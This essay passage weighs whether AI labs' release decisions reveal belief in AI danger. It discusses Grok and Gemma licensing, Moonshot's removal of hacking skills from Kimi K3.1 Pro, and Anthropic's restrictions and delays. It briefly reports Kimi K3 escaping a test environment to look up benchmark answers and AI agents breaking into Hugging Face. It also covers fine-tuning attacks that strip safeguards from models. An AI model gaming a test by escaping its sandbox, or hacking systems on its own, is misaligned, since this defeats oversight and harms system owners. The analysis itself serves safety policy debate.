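The license for Grok 2.5 suggests that xAI was protecting its commercial position. It forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose AI models, but allows fine-tuning Grok itself. The engineer Tim Kellogg described some of the terms as "anti-competitive", and Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* noted that they limit commercial derivatives. These limits would hinder a rival company much more than a terrorist, who would ignore the license. The European Open Source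 AI Index's *Grok 2* records that xAI published the finished weights but not the base model, the training code or any information about the training data.

Google, by contrast, loosened its terms. Earlier Gemma models came with a prohibited-use policy, but Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Neither change affected catastrophic risk much, because a contract won't deter someone planning mass murder.

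### Musk's complaint against OpenAI

Both of xAI's releases came soon after Musk had a reason to contrast himself with OpenAI. On February 29, 2024, he sued the company and Sam Altman for abandoning what he said was a founding agreement to develop AI openly and for the public's benefit. He claimed that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret mainly for commercial reasons rather than safety, and asked the court to make the company open its research. xAI published Grok-1 17 days after he sued. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court in August. The legal dispute later made public Altman's 2022 email about an open model.

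xAI released Grok 2.5 less than three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. In *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Jiang described the Grok release as part of the competition with Chinese developers and also noted OpenAI's recent release. Suing OpenAI for being closed would have been awkward for Musk while OpenAI was publishing better open models than his.

Musk's early views on openness were more complicated than his lawsuit implied. When he and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate. Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever sent him the email about becoming less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk replied only "Yup." Sutskever was responding to an article about a sudden jump in AI's abilities,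 and he worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system.

This exchange does not entirely undermine Musk's case, because his complaint left room for secrecy on safety grounds, which is different from closing research to make money. He could have agreed with Sutskever in 2016 and still sincerely objected to what OpenAI did with GPT-4. But he was also open to commercial reasons for secrecy. In early 2018 he forwarded OpenAI's leaders an email from Andrej Karpathy, who then worked for him at Tesla, and wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right". Karpathy had argued that an underfunded lab doing open research might only be helping Google for free, and proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

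Musk's conduct at xAI fits that email better than his 2015 interview. If he still thought wide distribution was the best protection against misuse, he would have a reason to publish his strongest model, as Zuckerberg's argument would also require. Instead, xAI sells access to its strongest model and publishes models it has replaced. This is much the same arrangement he sued OpenAI over, though the models xAI gives away are slightly older.

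### Small models and old models

Google publishes the weights of smaller models and xAI publishes those of older ones, so neither gives away its main product. However, limiting a model's size protects against danger in a different way than limiting its age.

Keeping models small doesn't cap their ability, because developers keep getting more out of the same number of parameters. The largest Gemma model has stayed at about 30 billion parameters since 2024, while its GPQA score has risen from 34.3% for Gemma 2 to 84.3% for Gemma 4. Even the smallest Gemma 4, with 2.3 billion parameters, slightly outscored the largest Gemma 3. To cap the danger through size, Google would have had to keep shrinking the models. It seems instead to have chosen a size that fits on ordinary hardware. In *Gemma 4*, Google describes the open models as a complement to Gemini, which suggests that it also doesn't want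 them to replace Gemini.

Waiting until a model is old before publishing it lets the developer see how customers use it before giving up control, and gives defenders time to fix the software flaws it can find. Other open models have often caught up by then, too. Publishing Grok 2.5, for example, added almost no marginal risk because it was already far behind the best open-weight models. Grok 2 had scored 56% on GPQA at its launch, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 81.3% in the US government's tests.

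But Musk's rule depends only on whether a newer version is ready. If xAI followed it strictly, it would publish every model it builds within a year or so, however dangerous. This was harmless for Grok-1, but it would be harmful for a model that could break into well-defended systems or help a novice make a virus, because six months or a year may not give defenders enough time. Musk, who puts the chance of annihilation at 20%, should want an exception for dangerous models, but his promise didn't include one.

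### Whether skipping a test shows a lack of concern

A developer that publishes a model without testing it gives more reason to doubt its concern than one that tests first, but how much more depends on what a test could have revealed. It was clear without an expensive study that Grok-1 couldn't cause a pandemic. As a rough estimate, a worried leader might skip the test for such a weak model with probability 0.6, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which moves an observer from even odds to a 60% probability that the leader is unconcerned. For a stronger model, the figures used above for Meta give a ratio of 3 and a probability of 75%. The figures for a developer that runs a serious test, as OpenAI did, give a probability of 33%.

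xAI's open releases belong with the weak models, so they reveal little about Musk. The launch of the closed Grok 4 in July 2025 reveals more. It was one of the strongest models in the world, and xAI offered it to the public without publishing any safety evaluation, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized. A report followed about six weeks later. Google had also been late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, by about three weeks. Neither delay proves that the company hadn't run tests, but xAI had much less of a record of publishing them.

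Gemma 4 is harder to judge. It was strong enough to deserve a proper test of misuse, and Google had the money and expertise to run one. If Google never tried, the ratio should be closer to 3 than to 1.5. But Google had tested Gemma 2 for several dangerous abilities, admits that it can't prevent malicious fine-tuning, and evaluates the Gemini models in detail. Its leaders may care about misuse but be overconfident that tests of Gemini cover Gemma.

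Google's decision to restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon also suggests that it takes the danger seriously. Google loses no sales by keeping weights private, but restricting a finished closed model meant turning away customers who would have paid. Publicity or fear of regulators may have been part of the motive, as critics suspected with GPT-2. Still, a company that thought the danger imaginary would have had a strong commercial reason to sell Argon to everyone. Musk has made no comparable decision, and his numerical warnings remain the main evidence that he is worried.

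## Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing a hazardous skill before release

Google and xAI limit the danger of their open releases by choosing which models to publish. A developer can also weaken a model's most dangerous ability before publishing the model. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company whose Kimi K2 was one of the models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, did this with its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training and published the weights on November 4, 2026.

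### What the cut changed

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which it had released in July. On its Kimi website, the company describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that it trained K3 much further, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), more than 20 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model.

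Moonshot removed cyber-related data both from the text K3.1 Pro learned from and from the environments in which it practiced tasks, but kept general coding. To see how much difference this made, it compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. The test was Moonshot's own and measured how often a model could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results:

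| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as published | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The published model still improved on K3 by almost 48 points, about five-sixths of the 57 points it would have gained with the material included. Exploiting a flaw probably depends mostly on reading code closely, using tools and not giving up, and the rest of the training taught all of these. That makes hacking hard to remove from a model that people want for programming.

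The cut also moved K3.1 Pro from nearly five points above DeepSeek's model to nearly five below it, which seems to have been the purpose. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it did not want its published models to push forward the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. Constantin took this to mean the frontier of freely available models. If so, the limit changed what Moonshot published, but the public gained less from it than the 9.5-point drop suggests. K3.1 Pro's score fell from 90.5% to 81%, but attackers can use DeepSeek's model instead, so the best open score fell only to 85.7%.

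However, "absolute frontier" taken literally includes closed models, so a developer following that rule could publish almost anything a few months after OpenAI or Anthropic had built something stronger.

### Caution without a famous warning

Moonshot's leaders are much less known for warning of catastrophe than Sam Altman or Elon Musk, and the company said it removed the skill because of the danger of hacking, not extinction or loss of control. So there is no prominent warning to compare with the release. The case is still useful because Moonshot took a precaution that several companies with more famous warnings did not.

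Moonshot had other reasons to look careful. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. About a week before the launch, China published draft rules that would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have started training K3.1 Pro before the draft came out, so the draft probably didn't prompt it to remove the skill, though the company may have known the rules were coming.

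Moonshot doesn't appear to have lost many customers by removing the skill either. Most buyers want a model that writes good software, and K3.1 Pro still does. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On the other hand, Moonshot had to train a second version to measure the effect of the removal, and it published the results even though the effect was modest. A company interested only in publicity could have announced the removal without them.

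Suppose, for illustration, that a developer seriously worried about AI hacking would publish a model this close to the frontier with probability 0.3, and an unworried one with probability 0.8. Publication then multiplies the odds that Moonshot is unworried by about 2.7. Suppose also that, having decided to publish, a worried developer would make such a cut with probability 0.6, and an unworried one with probability 0.2. The cut divides the odds by three. An observer who started at even odds would end at a 47% probability that Moonshot is unworried, so the precaution and the release nearly cancel out as evidence. A deeper cut that made the model noticeably worse at coding would be stronger evidence of the company's beliefs, because customers would notice.

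Moonshot also defended publishing weights at all, arguing that open models let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a good argument, but it conflicts with weakening the model's ability to write exploits. Defenders often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so the change makes the model somewhat less useful to them too. Moonshot evidently thought this was worth it.

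### Whether filtering survives retraining

Removing data is attractive because an attacker can quickly train a model to stop refusing, but should need longer to teach it something it never learned.

The most detailed test of this idea is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, so they controlled everything the models read. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon, without losing other knowledge. Their filter had two stages:

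1. A program searched every document for terms drawn from papers on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training set, stayed in.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, judged the rest and removed those it considered risky.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because picking the longest answer had scored 46% on the original test. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did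 not reduce their general knowledge.

Next, the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also broke some of those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

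But 10,000 steps isn't much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. An attacker who could do that could probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data is a bigger obstacle, because the biology datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

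Filtering also failed completely against a simpler attack, in which the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models used the passage as well as any other model. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this attack. No combination of defenses stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

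It is doubtful how much of this applies to K3.1 Pro. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began, but Moonshot started from K3, which was already trained. Unless Moonshot had also filtered K3's original training data, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and an attacker might only need to restore that knowledge.

Filtering may also work less well for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Hacking involves some precise facts, but a good programmer can work out much of the rest, as Moonshot's own scores suggest. Hacking data is also easier for an attacker to get than biology data, because practice challenges and reports of old flaws are free online and a computer can check whether an exploit works.

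Retraining would still take some skill and money. OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, and K3.1 Pro is so large that few criminals could afford to retrain it. A test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning would show how quickly retraining restores the missing 9.5 points.

OpenAI's milder filtering of its biology data had also made little difference to gpt-oss. But even if nobody could undo a filter, attackers would still have the 81% model.

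### How small steps cross a threshold

When developers judge releases by marginal risk, each new release raises the baseline for the next one.

Suppose a score of 80 on some hacking test means a model can break into a typical hospital's network on its own, and the best open-weight model scores 50. Several developers follow the same rule of publishing nothing more than five points above the best open model. Every two months, one of them publishes a model that scores five points higher than the last. After a year, the public has a model that scores 80 and can break into hospital networks. None of the developers would have published that model at the start, but each release added only five points, so they all followed the rule.

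The last release in this example also does far more harm than the first because it makes the break-ins possible, even though both add the same number of points. When nobody knows where the threshold lies, a small rise in a score is weak evidence that danger has risen only slightly.

As Constantin interpreted it, Moonshot's rule is stricter because it allows no increase at all. If every developer followed it perfectly, the best open model's score would stop rising. But tests are imperfect. Suppose each developer tries to match the best open model but misjudges its own model by four points, too low half the time and too high the other half. An underestimate leads it to publish a model four points stronger than the old best, while an overestimate leaves the top score unchanged because the old best model remains available. The top score therefore rises by an average of two points per release.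 With one release every two months, it would go from 50 to 80 in about 15 releases, or two and a half years.

Moonshot's evidence that K3.1 Pro stayed behind the open-weight frontier was a score it gave DeepSeek's model on its own test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the model did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, and was the first open-weight model to do so. If that is right, the release extended what open-weight models can do in long attacks, even though Moonshot had removed a hazardous skill. The two results could both be right, because writing single exploits and carrying out an attack from start to finish are different skills.

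A fixed limit would avoid the problem. A developer could compare each model with what was public on a set date, or name an ability it won't release whatever its competitors do. It would then sometimes have to withhold a model even when criminals could do nearly as much with a rival's. That would seem pointless to the developer and please its competitors, so a fixed limit would be better evidence than a relative one that the developer is worried.

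### How far open models have moved since gpt-oss

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in summer 2025, neither that model nor o3 could get through five simple simulated networks without hints. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier, and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

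OpenAI used different networks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. AISI's network also had no active human defenders or security software. Still, this is a big change in less than a year. According to The Decoder, K3's safeguards did not block exploit writing or attacks.

K3 was weaker at writing exploits for well-protected software. The agencies used a benchmark built from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Forkast reported 32% for K3 and 24% for the previous best open model. Moonshot's results for K3.1 Pro with the hazardous skill left in show how quickly such a gap might close, though they come from a different test.

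Several groups have estimated how many months open models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The research group Epoch AI has two estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered hacking, and Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) covered general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of tasks a model can handle, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

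| Ability | Source | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI | Leading models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General | Edwards and Emberson | Leading models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of task | Mozilla | Leading models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
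| General | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

Open models are probably three to seven months behind, depending on the ability and the test. The gap in hacking seems to have narrowed since 2025, although Barry's estimate is at the high end of AISI's range. The gap in general ability has changed little. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and slightly more in 2026.

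A steady gap between open and closed models means that open models are getting more dangerous as fast as closed ones. AISI found in December that open models had become better at hacking while the gap had broadly held. A developer could truthfully say that every release was several months behind the frontier, no matter how dangerous the releases became.

Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI calculated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model doesn't get as far, but an attacker could use it on about 70 targets for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

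GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, reached its first customers on September 3, 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download one with similar hacking ability between January and April 2027. An open model that capable could take longer to arrive, because AISI warned in July that the past gap doesn't predict whether open developers can repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. Removing as much hacking skill as Moonshot did would not delay its arrival much. Moonshot's published models gained almost 48 points on the company's hacking test in about 14 weeks, and at that pace the 9.5 points Moonshot removed amount to about three weeks of progress.

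## Anthropic: strong warnings and closed weights

Anthropic warns of catastrophe at least as strongly as OpenAI does, but it sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019 and signed the extinction statement in 2023. Even if publishing weights suggests that a company's leaders don't believe their warnings, Anthropic's closed weights don't prove that its leaders do, because the company's income depends on keeping the weights private.

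### What Amodei warns of

In a January 2026 essay quoted by Quartz, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. By September he was calling for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

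Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

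However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks careful developers can make AI safe. This argument could come from someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe or from someone who wants a respectable reason to keep building.

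Some critics suspect that the warnings are hype. Mark Riedl, who had made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, wrote in a post quoted by Scientific American that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". As with Zuckerberg's early skepticism, the timing is the best evidence against this, since Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, years before Anthropic existed and had anything to promote.

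### Why closed weights prove little

Anthropic does not appear to have published the weights of any Claude model. In July 2026 an analyst at Constellation Research suggested that Anthropic could answer its critics by releasing the weights of a "safe" one.

Suppose a company selling access to its best model would keep the weights private with probability 0.95 if its leaders believed in the danger, and 0.9 if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so an observer who started at even odds would, on learning that the weights were private, assign only about a 51% probability that the leaders believe in the danger.

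Old models are a better test, because releasing their weights would lose Anthropic few sales. Claude 2, from 2023, is far weaker than models anyone can now download, so its release would add almost no danger. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Yet Anthropic hasn't released Claude 2's weights, and neither fear of catastrophe nor lost revenue explains that decision well. The company may want to protect its training methods, or it may see too little benefit to bother. Amodei gave a reason for indifference unrelated to danger in 2025, when he told an interviewer that the open-source debate was a "red herring". He argued that language models are opaque, so outsiders can't develop them the way they develop open-source software (Fortune, 2025).

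### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to use in securing their software, citing a sharp increase in hacking ability. Other customers first got a model of the same class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

This meant Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model, much more than OpenAI gave up by holding back GPT-2. The danger was also more than a marketing claim. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

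Self-interest could also explain the restriction. It brought Anthropic much attention, a major hack traced to Claude would have been a disaster for the company, and competitors can't copy a model they can't use. If leaders who believed in the danger would restrict such a model with probability 0.5, and leaders who didn't would do so with probability 0.25, the restriction doubles the odds of belief and moves an observer from 50% to 67%. These numbers are guesses, but the restriction is surely stronger evidence of belief than the closed weights are. However, it mostly concerns hacking, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear losing control of AI.

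Closed weights did make it possible for Anthropic to let defenders go first and widen access later.

### Delays that competitors did not share

Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved. It was also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

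Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Securing the weights protects trade secrets as well as the public, so some of that time benefited Anthropic's business. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to affect the offering price.

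Still, a delay that only Anthropic bears is much better evidence than its call for everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made that call. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies might preserve its lead.

Anthropic has been less willing to act alone on the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Someone who believes the warnings could defend the difference, since a company that waits three months while its competitors don't may lose its influence over the AI race. But the difference suggests how long a delay Anthropic will currently accept when no other company has to wait.

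Its warnings may also harm Anthropic politically. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that, before the share sale, the company told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this is only slight evidence that Anthropic expected its warnings to harm it.

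### Open weights, chips and distillation

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

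Amodei replied on July 27 in a post for Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that he mainly feared an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, whether or not it published the weights. He also feared cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models. He thought open weights can make these more likely because developers can't easily apply safeguards, monitor use or recall the model.

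He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suggested, a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

His policies serve both the stated danger and the company's interests, with one exception.

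| Anthropic's position | How it addresses the danger | What it does for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China | Slows AI development by an authoritarian state | Slows Chinese competitors |
| Stop industrial-scale distillation | Protects the American lead | Makes Claude harder to imitate cheaply |
| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Could catch dangerous models before release | Adds costs that it can afford more easily than small competitors |
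| Don't ban US businesses from using Chinese open models | Makes little difference, since attackers are rarely legitimate businesses | Leaves it facing cheap competition |

The last position, Amodei's public opposition to the ban, is the most informative, because a company that wanted only protection would have supported the ban or at least kept quiet. However, he may also have wanted to calm customers and an industry that was angry with Anthropic.

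Amodei's position on distillation is the one that most resembles self-interest. He conceded that distillation can bring China within a few months of America's capabilities but can't let it match or surpass them. His fear of an authoritarian government taking the lead therefore doesn't justify the policy by itself. The policy is easier to justify alongside his call for a slowdown, because American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. But Anthropic would want to stop others from copying its product even if AI were perfectly safe.

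In June 2026, Anthropic also planned to limit how much Claude Fable 5 could help users develop rival AI models, without telling them. After researchers objected, it promised to make the restrictions visible, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Someone who feared that AI would speed up its own development might want such limits, but they also protect Anthropic's lead, because the company uses Claude in its own research.

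Mandatory testing could also be harder on open models than Amodei's post implies. Suppose a model can help build a biological weapon once someone has removed its refusals. The developer of a closed model might pass the test by monitoring users and blocking dangerous requests, but a developer that publishes the weights loses those safeguards. A fair test could therefore keep the strongest open models off the market without a general ban on open weights. That is the right result if the danger is real, though it would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition.

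### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. Besides the wait between models, Amodei had proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb these fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

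The point about fixed costs is sound. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Amodei's answer is to regulate only frontier models. In July he had welcomed proposals to fully exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption would cover most of Sacks's small custom models, but it would not help a developer that publishes a frontier model for free and has little revenue to pay auditors.

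Anthropic also supports rules that a company seeking regulatory capture would normally resist. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue violators. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions.

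Sacks had made a simpler challenge in September, telling the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He thought product liability should restrain them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei replied in November that liability was necessary but not enough, and that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". By then Anthropic had begun its own delay, which partly met Sacks's challenge.

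So the charge has some merit as a criticism of the policy, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic believes its warnings. A regulation can help the company that proposes it and still be a good idea. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) took a similar view of the July proposals. It found the cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restrictions might favor large AI companies.

### Critics who take the danger seriously

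On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety joined a coalition in publishing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit had earlier published the extinction warning that Amodei signed. The statement's signers declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", that it was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, and that it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

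They disagree about nearly everything else. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, campaigns for faster technological progress. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had also signed the extinction statement.

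The statement mostly accuses Anthropic of recklessness, not of doubting the danger. The signers described an attempt "to amass power in the name of the greater good", and people who seek power for that reason may be sincere. This accusation resembles Zuckerberg's complaint that closed labs concentrate power. But the signers also accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and if that is true, its warnings are partly advertising.

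Anthropic's reply is, in effect, Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which a successful company that takes precautions can push competitors to copy them. He wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company. He also argued that by racing toward superintelligence Anthropic makes others race too, which is a bad trade if its own precautions are "woefully inadequate".

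The signers' complaint about weakened pledges is the hardest to answer. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers cited this decision, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Anthropic still delayed training in November, so it is willing to slow down when its leaders choose to. A promise to pause would have committed them in advance, and breaking it would have been embarrassing. Without one, outsiders have to trust that Amodei will make the same choice when the delay would be much longer than six weeks.
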